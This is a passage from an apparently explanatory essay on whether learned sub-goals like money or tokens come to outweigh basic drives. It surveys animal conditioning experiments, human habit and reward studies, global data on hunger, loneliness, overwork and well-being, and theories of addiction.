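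It is also uncertain how far the finding extends beyond salt. Zhang and colleagues note that in several earlier studies, rats short of sodium swallowed a sour or bitter liquid that they had once tasted mixed with salt, even if they had not tasted salt since the shortage began. This supports Robinson and Berridge, but these studies also used salt, and animals may have a special built-in mechanism for a mineral they can't live without. The evidence from food tends to point the other way. *The role of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis*, a review of how cues affect action, reports that approach to a food cue is often less sensitive to changes in the food's value than approach to the place where the food arrives.

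Actions seem to lag behind the need even when an animal needs salt. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which sodium-deprived rats failed to do things that would get them salt until they had tasted it in that state. They think their own rats behaved differently because they had a distinct object in front of them that could become attractive. If so, a rat's interest in a cue can reflect its current need while its estimate of an action's value is still out of date.

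### The raccoon and the coins

Keller and Marian Breland studied with Skinner and then trained animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described a raccoon they had rewarded with food for putting coins into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it in. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes at a time rubbing them together and dipping them in and out of the box. It did this more as time went on, even though the rubbing and dipping brought no food.

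The Brelands had a similar problem with pigs, which had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. A pig would start out quick and eager, but over some weeks it would slow down and begin dropping the coin, pushing it along the ground with its snout and tossing it in the air. One pig ended up taking about ten minutes to carry four coins roughly six feet. It did not get enough to eat in a day, and making it hungrier didn't help.

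Here a means seems to have interfered with its own end. Judged by the animals' drives, the priority is mistaken, and for the pig seriously so. But the want did not outlive its drive, because the animals were hungry throughout. They also still got food whenever they deposited the required number of coins, which would have kept renewing whatever attraction the coins had.

The Brelands blamed instinct and called the effect "instinctive drift". Raccoons rub and dip their food, and pigs root for theirs. Each species spoiled the trick with its own feeding behaviour, which no trainer had rewarded. Instinct seems to explain what the animals did with the coins, but not why they did it to coins, which are of no natural interest to a raccoon. The raccoon must have learned to treat them like food because they led to food.

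Later experiments with levers support this combination of learning and instinct. Kearns and Weiss (2004), in *Sign-tracking (autoshaping) in rats*, found that rats approached and handled a lever that came before food but ignored one that came before intravenous cocaine, though they would work for the same doses. Rats therefore seem to handle an object when it predicts something they would handle and eat, rather than whenever it predicts something they want. It also helps if the cue is an object. *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus* (2014) reports that after a lever and a sound together had signaled food, rats worked harder for the lever than for the sound. The difference came mainly from the rats that tend to approach such levers.

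The raccoon was probably directing a built-in behavior at a learned target, the coins. There is no sign that it wanted to own coins or to have more of them. The Brelands reported what they saw as trainers, without comparison groups, so it is hard to say how often this happens or how much food an animal loses as a result.

### What makes learned rewards last or fade

Rigoli suggests that long training may protect a learned reward from devaluation, as it does lever pressing, but nobody has tested this. The number of pairings is probably not the only factor. *Elements of a compound elicit little conditioned reinforcement* (Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1962 experiment in which Egger and Miller started a tone, then added a light, and ended both when the food came. The light was paired with food as reliably as the tone was, but the tone had already signaled that food was coming. Egger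 and Miller argued that a cue becomes a learned reward mainly through the information it gives. If they are right, a cue that adds no information can be paired with food many times and still gain little value as a reward.

**Intermittent pairing** makes learned behaviour last longer once the reward stops, partly because the animal needs more evidence to detect the change. If pressing a lever has always produced a reward, one failure is already a sign that something has changed. If it has produced a reward at random one time in ten, a run of ten failures happens by chance about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so a rat has little reason to give up. This also makes it harder to distinguish lagging behaviour from detached behaviour, since an animal needs longer to learn that a rare reward has stopped.

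Avoidance can keep a learned want going without any reward. Suppose a rat learns to run to the other side of a box when it hears a tone that comes before a shock. If the experimenter then disconnects the shock, a rat that always runs in time never finds out, so it can keep running. Running may also bring its own learned reward. Rigoli describes experiments from 2014 in which animals preferred options that produced a safety signal, a cue they had learned to associate with no shock. He adds that researchers have yet to show that animals want this signal for itself, apart from the safety it predicts.

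An animal that has stopped reacting to a cue in one box will often react to it again in another, and sometimes the reaction returns in the same box after a time, with no apparent cause. Rigoli infers that the cue may have kept its value, and that the animal may have learned only that this value doesn't apply in that place or at that time. The evidence comes from simple reactions to cues, and he notes that no one has shown the same for cues that animals work to get. If it does hold for them, counting lever presses until they stop would underestimate how long learned rewards last.

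Chains of cues may matter most for something like money, which is often several steps from any meal. In an experiment published in 1980, Rescorla first taught animals that a visual cue meant food. He then played a tone before the visual cue, without giving any food, and finally devalued the food. The animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but still reacted to the tone. They had learned the tone's value from the visual cue before the food was devalued, and they apparently did not revise it afterward. In a similar experiment on fear, rats stopped reacting to a cue for shock after experimenters repeatedly presented it without the shock, but they still reacted to a second cue that they had learned to fear through the first.

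Rigoli concludes that the tone had become an end in itself and was no longer a means to food. But Rescorla measured only whether the animals reacted when they heard the tone. As Rigoli points out, nobody has yet devalued the food and then tested whether an animal will press a lever to hear the tone.

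## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters can simply tell people that a reward is now worthless, whereas Balleine's rats had to taste it to learn this. People will also work for points and other tokens, which are much more like money than a light is. But participants know that someone is watching, and most want to be helpful, which can look a lot like attachment to the task.

### Pressing for unwanted food

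In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) gave the devaluation test to 32 young adults who liked both chocolate and corn chips. They fasted for at least six hours and then lay in a brain scanner. When one abstract picture appeared, they could press a button as often as they liked to earn M&Ms, and when another appeared, a different button earned Fritos. A new reward became available about every ten seconds, and the next press collected it.

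Half the participants trained for 16 minutes on one day, and the other half trained six times as long over three days. Tricomi and colleagues then asked everyone to eat one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant, and put them back in the scanner for three minutes with the same instructions but no rewards.

People with little training pressed less for the food they had just eaten, but not for the other food. People with long training pressed about equally for both (group difference, F(1,29) = 7.9, p < 0.05). Both groups said they now liked the eaten food less, so a remaining appetite for it does not explain why the second group kept pressing. In that group, a brain region that roughly corresponds to one that rats need for habits also responded more strongly to the pictures as training went on, although a direct comparison of the two groups did not show this.

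Even at face value, this effect is small compared with a lifetime of hoarding. Pressing takes almost no effort, and participants on their third day in the scanner may have repeated what they did on the first two. Three minutes is also too short to tell a lagging sub-goal from a detached one, and the participants, like heavily trained rats, may have pressed without wanting anything.

The effect has also been hard to repeat. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments in which longer training failed to produce stronger habits. Two tried to replicate Tricomi's experiment. Two more used a task in which people learned to avoid an unpleasant outcome. The fifth used a "slips-of-action" task, in which people learn to respond to pictures for rewards and must then hold back when a picture leads to a reward that no longer counts. De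 Wit's group concluded that people with compulsive disorders may fail such tests because of weak planning rather than strong habits.

Four laboratories jointly tested whether longer training makes people's behavior more habitual. Their preregistered study, *Determining the Effects of Training Duration on the Behavioral Expression of Habitual Control in Humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022), found no overall effect of the amount of training. People who reported less emotional stress did seem to form habits as they trained, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test.

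Some researchers now look at how quickly people respond. In one task, people practise responding in some contexts much more than in others, and can correct themselves partway through a response. With the most practice, people leaned towards the familiar behaviour when they responded fast, and less so when they took longer. This may be why older tests, which usually give people time to think, so often show no such effect. The result also suggests that long practice creates a brief pull towards an old action, which people can override.

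### Choosing a goal out of habit

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested the idea that people choose goals out of habit, as they do simple actions like pressing a button, and then plan carefully how to reach those goals. Their example is a journalist who sets out to get interviews every working day because interviews were worth having in the past. She still has to work out how to reach the president one day and a dissident the next. Choosing goals by habit saves effort, because nobody has time to compare every goal they might pursue.

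One version of their task has four buttons, and on each turn the participant chooses between two of them. Buttons 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue screen, while buttons 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one. Each button has the same small chance of leading to a green screen instead.

Suppose someone presses button 1 to get to blue, lands on green by accident, and finds a large reward there. On the next turn the choice is between buttons 3 and 4. What they do depends on how they learn:

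- **A planner** learns that green is good. But every button is equally likely to lead there, so this is no reason to prefer button 3 or button 4.
- **Someone with a habit of pressing certain buttons** now favours button 1, which isn't on offer.
- **Someone with a habit of choosing certain goals** now favours aiming for blue, because that was the goal when the reward came. They know that button 3 leads to blue, so they press it.

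This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the size of the mistake. Aiming for blue and aiming for red each have a stored value of 5, and the person also expects a reward of 5 from each screen. Every button leads to its usual screen 80% of the time and to green 20% of the time. Green now gives a reward of 9, and the person moves the relevant estimate a fifth of the way towards 9.

Stored worth of aiming for blue = 5 + 0.2 × (9 − 5) = 5.8

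Stored worth of aiming for red = 5

Planner's estimate for either button = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5.8 = 5.16

The planner has no preference, whereas the person with the goal habit prefers blue by 0.8, although blue itself has paid nothing extra.

In several experiments, people behaved like the third learner. This required some understanding of the task, because they had to know that a different button led to the same place. So skilful planning is poor evidence that someone has recently thought about whether the goal is worth having. For example, Ruth could compare the interest rates of ten banks every January without asking what the savings are for.

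The experiment is weaker evidence about goals that outlive their purpose. Participants credited a reward to the wrong goal, but the experimenters never made that goal worthless and then tested whether participants would give it up. If blue kept yielding low rewards, its stored value should fall, as it would for any sub-goal whose value lags behind its rewards.

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, considered the opposite arrangement, in which a person deliberately chooses a goal and then carries out a practised sequence of actions to reach it. For example, someone may decide to drive to the shops but take her usual route to the office. The two accounts can predict similar choices in tasks of this kind. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, designed two experiments to test whether people learn from stored values or deliberately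 choose practised sequences, and found evidence of both.

In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) tested whether a habitual goal would persist after its rewards ended. Their 86 participants watched a field of moving shapes and judged its main colour, shape or direction of movement. A symbol on the screen showed which feature to judge. For each person, correct answers about one feature had an 85% chance of earning a reward, while correct answers about the other two had a 15% chance. After six blocks of 96 trials and a six-minute break, the participants did another 192 trials, knowing that they could no longer earn rewards.

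Participants were still slightly better at the rule that used to pay well. They answered 1.7% faster, and their odds of being right were 1.15 times as high, which would take someone from 74% correct to about 77%. A full habit should also have interfered with following the other rules. Ballard and colleagues tested this by comparing how well people followed a low-paying rule when it alternated with the high-paying one and when it alternated with the other low-paying one, and found no reliable difference. Reward seems to have made people better at a goal without making it harder for them to switch away from it. But the symbol told them which rule to follow on every trial, so they never had to choose between goals, and they lost nothing by trying hard at the old rule.

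People may find it harder to give up a goal when they are avoiding something. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that people tended to stick with a goal of avoiding punishment, but found only suggestive evidence that they did the same with goals of seeking reward. People also planned more when seeking reward. This problem differs from that of a rat that keeps avoiding a shock because it never finds out the shock has been disconnected. A person with both problems would be especially slow to give up an old precaution, and saving money is often a precaution.

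### Points and chocolates

The experiments most like the miser's case use a **medium**, a token that people earn through effort and can exchange for something they want. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) tested whether adding a medium would change people's choices when the available rewards stayed the same.

In one experiment, people chose between a six-minute task that earned vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned pistachio. Most chose the shorter task. Other participants earned points instead, 60 for the six-minute task and 100 for the seven-minute task. They could exchange the points only for the same ice cream, vanilla for 60 or pistachio for 100. Most of these participants chose the longer task, although most also said that they preferred vanilla.

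Take someone for whom vanilla is worth 10 and pistachio 8, and who counts each minute of work as a cost of 1. Without points, the short task is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the long one 8 − 7 = 1. Now let each point carry a small worth of its own, *w*:

short task = 4 + 60*w*

long task = 1 + 100*w*

The long task has the higher total when 40*w* is more than 3, that is, when *w* is above 0.075. At 0.1 per point, the short task totals 10 and the long task 11, so this person works an extra minute for the ice cream she likes less. This is the same kind of error as the conflation Marklund and colleagues describe.

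People could make this choice without valuing points in themselves, though. They had first seen these points only minutes earlier, which left little time for Mill's process of association. They more likely applied a rule of thumb that a bigger number is better, which usually works for prices, wages and exam marks. Some may also have inferred that pistachio was the better ice cream because it required more points. Following the rule of thumb here is a mistake by people's own judgement, but many might well go back to the short task after a few rounds of eating pistachio.

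In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied a different mistake, earning more than one can use. Participants listened to pleasant music and could press a key to interrupt it with an unpleasant noise. Hearing enough noise earned them a chocolate. In a second period they could eat what they had earned, but they knew they could not take any away.

Participants on a high rate of pay expected to eat just under four chocolates and earned nearly eleven. They had to listen to the same amount of noise for each chocolate, so nearly two thirds of the noise they heard was for chocolate they didn't expect to eat. Participants on a low rate did about as much work and were less likely to earn too much. Hsee's group called this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

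Other explanations are possible. Caution about the future could justify a real miser's hoarding, but it explains little here because the chocolate was no use after the session. A person unsure of her appetite might sensibly earn one or two extra chocolates, but hardly seven. Boredom is more plausible, since pressing a key is something to do. But the people whom the experimenters prevented from earning too much were happier, which suggests that they had not needed the occupation.

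Participants may have pressed the key to please the experimenter, which is harder to rule out. An experimenter who gives people a key and offers to pay them for pressing it seems to be inviting them to press. A wish to please would also explain why people did about the same amount of work whatever the pay.

A rule of thumb, to keep working while the pay is good, probably explains most of this behavior. Outside a laboratory, people can usually keep what they earn, so they seldom regret following the rule. Working out how much is enough takes effort that may not be worthwhile. If so, the participants were applying a policy that suits most jobs to a situation designed to make it fail. This fits Hsee's account quite well, because a rule of thumb is useful when people don't stop to think.

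Prompting people to consider what their earnings were for reduced the overearning. Someone who wanted to accumulate chocolates for their own sake would have had no reason to stop after such a reminder. The participants seem to have wanted chocolates to eat and to have lost track of how many they could eat. Their priorities were mistaken, both by their own judgement and by how happy they were, but nothing suggests that accumulating chocolates had become an end in itself.

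A person who had a definite amount in mind might have stopped without the reminder. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn targets for things like financial stability or professional status, much as the body has targets for water and warmth. On this account, reward is how much closer a person gets to her target, so once Ruth has as much money as she is aiming for, another deposit gives her no further reward.

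The account also implies that the more a person neglects a need, the more it counts in their next choice. Suppose Ruth is two units short of her targets for both savings and company. Her straight-line distance from where she wants to be is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83. Gaining two units of savings would reduce that distance to 2, while gaining one unit of each would reduce it to √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so she does better by attending to both.

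An agent like this can acquire a new want without it displacing the old ones, as long as the target stays fixed. If Ruth raises her savings target whenever she nears it, the money will keep competing with the company however much she has. Juechems and Summerfield offer this as a theory that fits a range of earlier findings, and the chocolate experiment does not test it. The participants may have had no target until someone asked them to think of one.

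### The case for stubborn goals

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people who stick to a goal for too long in an experiment may have a habit that serves them well elsewhere. They start from the fact that people become attached to goals very quickly. They describe an experiment by Chu and Schulz (2022) in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to stay with their choice once they learned this, although they had not yet put any time or effort into it. The "sunk cost" explanation, that people carry on to avoid wasting what they have put in, can't account for this.

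Sticking to a goal can save effort. Holton and colleagues give the example of someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne. She can then ignore other recipes and restaurants, and avoid switching between half-made plans. She can also ask a housemate to pick up the pasta, though the housemate would be annoyed if she then made a curry instead. An experiment that counts only points doesn't measure these benefits.

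A fixed goal can also protect a plan from temptation. People often prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, and then switch when the smaller one is close. A common formula for this divides the worth of a reward by one plus the delay. Say that a takeaway is worth 5 and available in nine hours, and that a home-made lasagne is worth 8 and will be ready in ten:

in the morning: takeaway 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, lasagne 8 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.73

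nine hours later: takeaway 5 ÷ 1 = 5, lasagne 8 ÷ 2 = 4

A person may prefer lasagne to another meal in the morning but not in the evening, though neither meal has changed. Someone who sticks to the morning's choice eats the better dinner. The argument that goals work this way is stronger than the direct evidence for it. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which reminding people of a goal, such as studying, made them slower to recognise a word for a temptation, such as "basketball". They also say that computational modellers have done little work on the question.

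This defence applies to the policy in general, but not to every use of it. Refusing to reconsider her savings plan may have kept Ruth from wasting her wages at twenty-five, but it may also keep her at home alone at sixty. The important question is whether people notice when a goal has stopped being worthwhile.

People pursuing a goal seem to notice changes in its value much better than changes in the alternatives. In a 2024 experiment by Holton and colleagues, participants worked step by step towards a chosen goal while the value of that goal and of the alternatives kept changing. As they got further, they attended less and less to the alternatives, even when switching would have been better, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. The people most committed to their goals were also worst at reporting what the alternatives had looked like, so part of their reluctance to switch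 came from not looking at the alternatives.

That is fairly good evidence against the idea that people lock on to a goal and pursue it regardless. It gives less reason to expect people to stop pursuing money once they no longer need it. A miser's savings never visibly lose value, because they buy as much bread as ever. But he no longer needs them for bread, and the things he could do instead of saving have become more worthwhile. If people mostly watch the goal they already have, they are likely to miss this change.

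Holton and colleagues also report a meta-analysis in which people who were better at letting go of goals had less stress and better well-being. But among people at risk of depression, those who let go more easily had more depressive symptoms. Both findings are correlations, and the second may exist because depression makes people give up on goals.

Holton and colleagues' remaining argument comes closest to Allport's. Some reasons for acting are too remote or abstract to guide a person from minute to minute, so she adopts a concrete goal that rewards her along the way. They borrow the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's example of a person who takes up a sport for exercise or company and, once the game is under way, wants to win. Wanting to win probably gets her more exercise than thinking about her health would, but it can also keep her playing on a bad knee. A want of this kind can vanish as soon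 as the game ends, as when a child spends half an hour building a tower and then knocks it down. They list as an open question when and how a goal becomes rewarding in itself, independently of any outside reward.

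## How well people satisfy their basic drives

A laboratory experiment can show that someone will earn more chocolates than she can eat, but population figures are better for judging whether acquired wants leave people hungry or lonely over a whole life. These figures suggest that most people do fairly well. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years, 8.4 years more than in 1995. Much of the gain probably came from medicine and clean water, which protect people whatever they want, so it is only weak evidence that people order their goals well.

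It is more useful to consider each drive separately and ask why people fail to satisfy it. A woman may go hungry because she has no money, because soldiers have cut off her town, or because she spends her wages on something she needs less than food. Only the last is a mistaken priority, and official hunger figures rarely separate it from the other two.

### Food

FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), the yearly report from the UN's food agency and four partners, estimates that 645 million people faced hunger in 2025. UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026) puts this at 7.8% of the world's population, down from 8.6% in 2022. On a broader measure, 2.1 billion people, about a quarter of the world, at times had to eat less or worse food than they needed.

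Most of this shortfall comes from a lack of means, not from how hungry people rank their goals. Hunger affects 20% of people in Africa, and two thirds of Africans cannot afford a healthy diet. Conflict, extreme weather and cuts in aid could undo recent progress, according to the report.

In *The Economic Lives of the Poor* (2007), the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo found that extremely poor rural households in most of the countries they studied spent between 56% and 78% of their budgets on food. Some of the rest went on tobacco, alcohol and festivals. A family that eats less to hold a festival is trading one drive against another, because the festival serves the wish for company.

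More people now live with obesity than go hungry. According to WHO's *Obesity*, the share of adults with obesity rose from 7% in 1990 to 16% in 2022. WHO's *Obesity and overweight* (2025) reports the 2022 total as 890 million adults.

The most likely explanation is that hunger works much as it always has, but food is now cheap, high in calories and always nearby. Human genes cannot have changed much in thirty years, whereas diets and daily life have. WHO also points to a fall in physical activity as work has changed and more people have moved to cities and gained access to transport. If this is right, no learned goal has displaced eating, and people are satisfying the original drive to an extent that harms their health.

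A fault in the drive itself can have the same result. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes people born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness. They crave food constantly, and their brains respond strongly to the sight of it even after a meal. If one of them wants to eat less but eats anyway, she is acting against her own judgement because her hunger drive is faulty, not because she has mistaken a means for an end.

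Learned rewards may still play some part. Food cues set off strong responses in the brains of some obese people who binge, and advertisers spend a good deal of money creating such cues. It is unclear how much of the worldwide rise in obesity this explains.

### Safety, sleep and sex

The murder rate is probably the most dependable worldwide measure of safety. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global Study on Homicide 2023* reports about 458,000 killings in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. A murder victim's drive to stay alive fails because of what someone else did, so the rate doesn't measure the victim's priorities.

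Sleep is a more promising case, because people often choose to go without it. Surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention regularly find that about a third of American adults sleep less than seven hours a night. Some have insomnia or a new baby. But *Sociodemographic Characteristics and Waking Activities and Their Role in the Timing and Duration of Sleep* (Basner, Spaeth and Dinges, 2014), which analyzed American time diaries, found that paid work was the main activity that short sleepers did more of. This is consistent with people sacrificing a basic drive for a learned sub-goal, but also with the simpler explanation that they have two jobs and need both.

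In surveys, many people say they want more sex than they have. *Changes in, and Factors Associated with, Frequency of Sex in Britain* (Wellings et al., 2019) reported that in 2012 about half of women and nearly two thirds of men aged 16 to 44 would have liked sex more often. The fall in frequency since 2001 was steepest among people over 25 and couples who lived together, so a shortage of partners cannot be the whole cause. Tiredness and long working hours are plausible causes, but the survey could not establish them. Wanting more sex is also weak evidence of deprivation, because people can want more of something they already have enough of.

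### Company

The WHO defines loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections people want and the ones they have, according to the University of Exeter's *Exeter input on global report on how loneliness affects one in six*. Social isolation is the objective lack of contact. Loneliness is the better measure of an unmet drive, because a hermit can be content alone and a married man with a busy office can be lonely every day.

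About one person in six was lonely between 2014 and 2023, and WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year. The link may not be wholly causal, because illness also makes people lonely. Loneliness is about twice as common as hunger, even though most lonely people presumably live near other people. If acquired wants are crowding out any basic drive, the drive for company seems a likely one.

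WHO reports that loneliness is most common in lower-income countries, where it affects nearly one in four people, and among adolescents and young adults, at about one in five. This does not fit well with the idea that people are mostly lonely because they kept chasing money after they had enough. If that were so, loneliness should be most common in rich countries and among the middle-aged. Poverty can cause loneliness directly, because relatives move away to find work or people lack the time or money for visits.

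These figures do not rule out people like Ruth, the saver who turns down evenings out because they cost money. The survey would count her as lonely if she minds spending those evenings alone. But it would not record why she was alone, so the share of lonely people who are like her is unknown.

### Overwork and oversaving

Detached sub-goals are most likely to be common in work, since nearly everyone starts working for the wage. WHO and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that 488 million people had worked at least 55 hours a week in 2016. But long hours are not evidence of a detached sub-goal, because a street vendor who works 70 hours a week to feed her children is still working to meet a basic need.

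*The Prevalence of Workaholism* (2023), a meta-analysis by Andersen, Djugum and colleagues, estimated that about 15% of workers work compulsively. The figure is shaky because the studies used different questionnaires and cut-offs, and many recruited whoever was willing to answer. The questionnaires also cover whether people feel driven to work and neglect other things for it, but not whether they have enough money. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether their work has become detached from its original purpose of earning money.

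Lotteries come closer to a devaluation test, because they make a wage worth less to people picked by chance. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, followed Swedish winners through tax records. Winners soon earned less, by about 1.1% of the prize each year, and the drop lasted. Someone who won a million kronor, for example, earned about 11,000 kronor a year less than she would have without the prize.

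So people work somewhat less when they need the wage less, and they don't take years to adjust. Most keep working, but most of the prizes were too small to retire on, so those winners still needed some of their wage. The job may also serve other drives, if a winner likes the company at work or finds the job interesting. The study is good evidence that earning is at least somewhat sensitive to need. It is much less informative about the few people, like Allport's businessman, who go on working when they could easily stop.

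Excessive saving is even harder to count. In *Tightwads and Spendthrifts*, Rick, Cryder and Loewenstein (2008) asked more than 13,000 people about the gap between how they spend and how they would like to. "Tightwads", who find paying so unpleasant that they spend less than they think they should, outnumbered "spendthrifts", who spend more than they think they should, by about three to two. By their own judgement, tightwads have their priorities wrong, and this is apparently common, although the sample was mostly newspaper readers and other volunteers. But tightwads dislike parting with money, which is different from wanting to have more of it.

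The data are weakest for neglected friendships. Loneliness surveys measure the result and time diaries measure hours, but neither shows whether a person gave up friends for money when she already had enough, and kept doing so after noticing the loss. No large survey seems to cover all of these points, so it is unclear whether many such people exist.

### Does pursuing money make people less happy?

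If people often put acquired wants ahead of their drives, that should affect how they feel. *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (Tay and Diener, 2011), the broadest study of this, used Gallup surveys of about 60,000 people in 123 countries. It covered food and shelter, safety, company, respect, skill and control over one's own life. People who met more of these needs were happier nearly everywhere. Food and shelter mattered most for how people rated their lives as a whole, while company and respect mattered most for whether they had felt good the day before.

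In one survey, people generally met their needs for food and safety before their other needs. But company was associated with feeling better even among those who were short of food, and meeting each need contributed to how people felt largely independently of the others. This suggests that a person can't make up for having no friends by eating better or, presumably, by saving more. The survey compared different people at one time, though, and cheerful people may find it easier to make friends.

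Dittmar, Bond and colleagues (2014) asked a more pointed question in *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being*, a meta-analysis of 259 samples. "Materialism" here means giving money and possessions a high place among one's goals. On the most widely used questionnaires it had a correlation of −0.19 with well-being. To find the share of the differences between people that this accounts for, we square it:

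(−0.19)² ≈ 0.036, or under 4%.

When researchers measured only how much people cared about money, the correlations were between −0.08 and −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. The most common questionnaires also ask whether people believe possessions would make them happier. Unhappy people have more reason to agree with that, so the larger correlation may arise partly because these questionnaires also measure unhappiness.

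The direction of cause is also uncertain. Materialism may lead people to neglect company and rest, and Dittmar's group found that poor satisfaction of psychological needs could statistically account for the link. But people may also turn to money because they feel insecure. *Changes in Materialism, Changes in Psychological Well-Being* (2014) reports a small experiment that supports the first direction. Kasser and colleagues randomly assigned American adolescents to sessions that discouraged materialism, and self-esteem rose over the following months among those who had been most materialistic. However, self-esteem is only one part of well-being, and the sessions taught other things that could have raised it.

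In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at around $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) resolved the disagreement by reanalysing Killingsworth's data, in which more than 33,000 working Americans had reported their feelings by phone at random moments. Happiness levelled off at about $100,000 only for the least happy fifth or so, and for everyone else it kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of income.

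On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of income adds the same amount, so going from $25,000 to $50,000 makes as much difference as going from $100,000 to $200,000. An extra $1,000 is worth about eight times as much to someone on $25,000 as to someone on $200,000. The person on $200,000 still benefits from more money, so wanting it is not an obvious mistake unless she gives up something that has kept its full value, such as sleep or an evening with her sister.

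Lotteries can show whether money causes happiness, which income studies of this kind still can't. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish winners between 5 and 22 years after they won. Large prizes made people lastingly more satisfied with their lives but had a smaller and less certain effect on their happiness. In 2024 Killingsworth reported that very wealthy people were more satisfied than people who earned over $500,000 a year, although he was comparing separate samples. Later work has mostly counted against the idea that money stops mattering. But lottery winners get the money without working long hours, so these results leave open whether earning it is worth those hours.

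### Addiction

Addiction appears to develop quite differently from the way Ruth learned to value money, though at first it seems like the clearest case of a want that has separated from its original drive. A man starts drinking to enjoy himself with friends and ends up drinking alone, against his own wishes, even though it harms his health and keeps him from company.

Robinson and Berridge's review is mainly about this difference. Their theory starts from a distinction between **wanting**, the pull towards a reward or a cue for it, and **liking**, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, appears to drive only wanting. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas never chose to eat or drink, but they still made the same lip-licking face as other rats when experimenters put sugar water in their mouths.

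According to the theory, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive in some people, and this change, called sensitization, can last for years after they stop. Because dopamine drives wanting and not liking, they want the drug more without enjoying it more. The craving comes in bursts, mostly when there is a cue. Flight attendants who smoke usually feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over and they can soon smoke.

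The formula from the salt experiment can represent this. Suppose seeing a bar has a learned value of 3 for someone, and we ignore what happens afterward. When log κ is 0, the pull is 3. If sensitization raises log κ to 5, the pull rises to 8, even though the drink is no better than before.

Some of the best evidence from people comes from a side effect of certain medicines for Parkinson's disease. These medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of the patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. The medicine is very probably the cause, because unmedicated patients are less prone to such behaviour than other people. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed at the same high level.

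That last result affects how we classify addiction. If the drinker still enjoys the drink as much as ever, drinking still serves its original purpose, even though the want has grown out of all proportion to the pleasure. The drug looks like a detached sub-goal only when the pleasure has gone. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of the drug and another for salt water. The users insisted that both were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

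People also come to want money and drugs in different ways. Ruth values money because of what it has led to, and if it stops leading to those things, she can learn that from experience. A drug acts directly on the wanting system each time she takes it. Disappointment does much less to correct this kind of want, so a recovered addict may relapse after months without the drug, even though she is no longer in withdrawal and doesn't expect to enjoy it much.

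Other researchers explain addiction by the need to escape withdrawal, by habit or by weak self-control. Robinson and Berridge, who are defending their own theory, accept that all of these contribute but argue that none is the main cause. Withdrawal from cocaine is fairly mild, for instance, and someone who has to find money and a dealer every day must keep making new plans, which habit alone can't explain. Theorists who regard addiction as a choice can point out that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many people who abuse drugs when young stop by their thirties or forties.

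Sensitization may extend beyond drugs. Gamblers' brains react strongly to gambling cues, and animals are more attracted to a cue that brings a reward half the time than to one that always brings it. A businessman whose deals only sometimes succeed might be affected in a similar way, but there is little direct evidence of this for work or saving.

Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, separates addictions from ordinary goals by how long the preference lasts. An addict prefers the drug when it is close and regrets it before and after. Ainslie argues that a steady preference for the drug would differ from a normal goal only in eventually reducing her reproductive success. By this test, a miser who never wavers is not addicted to money, but one who resolves every January to visit his daughter and refuses every spring to buy the ticket might well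 be.

### Wanting children and leaving descendants

Contraception makes it easy for couples to satisfy the drive for sex, and often the wish for company, without the pregnancy that explains why the sex drive evolved. Ainslie uses birth control as his example of how what rewards people can differ from what spreads their genes, and calls the connection between the two "purely historic".

Other people may do well by the standard of reproductive success but badly by their own judgement, and some of them may also do badly by their drives. In a survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries by UNFPA, the UN's population fund, one in three adults had experienced an unintended pregnancy (UNFPA, 2025). A quarter of men and a third of women in the survey had at some time felt unable to say no to sex. UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025) reports that in Nigeria, where women have five children on average,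 more than one in ten people expected to have more children than they wanted.

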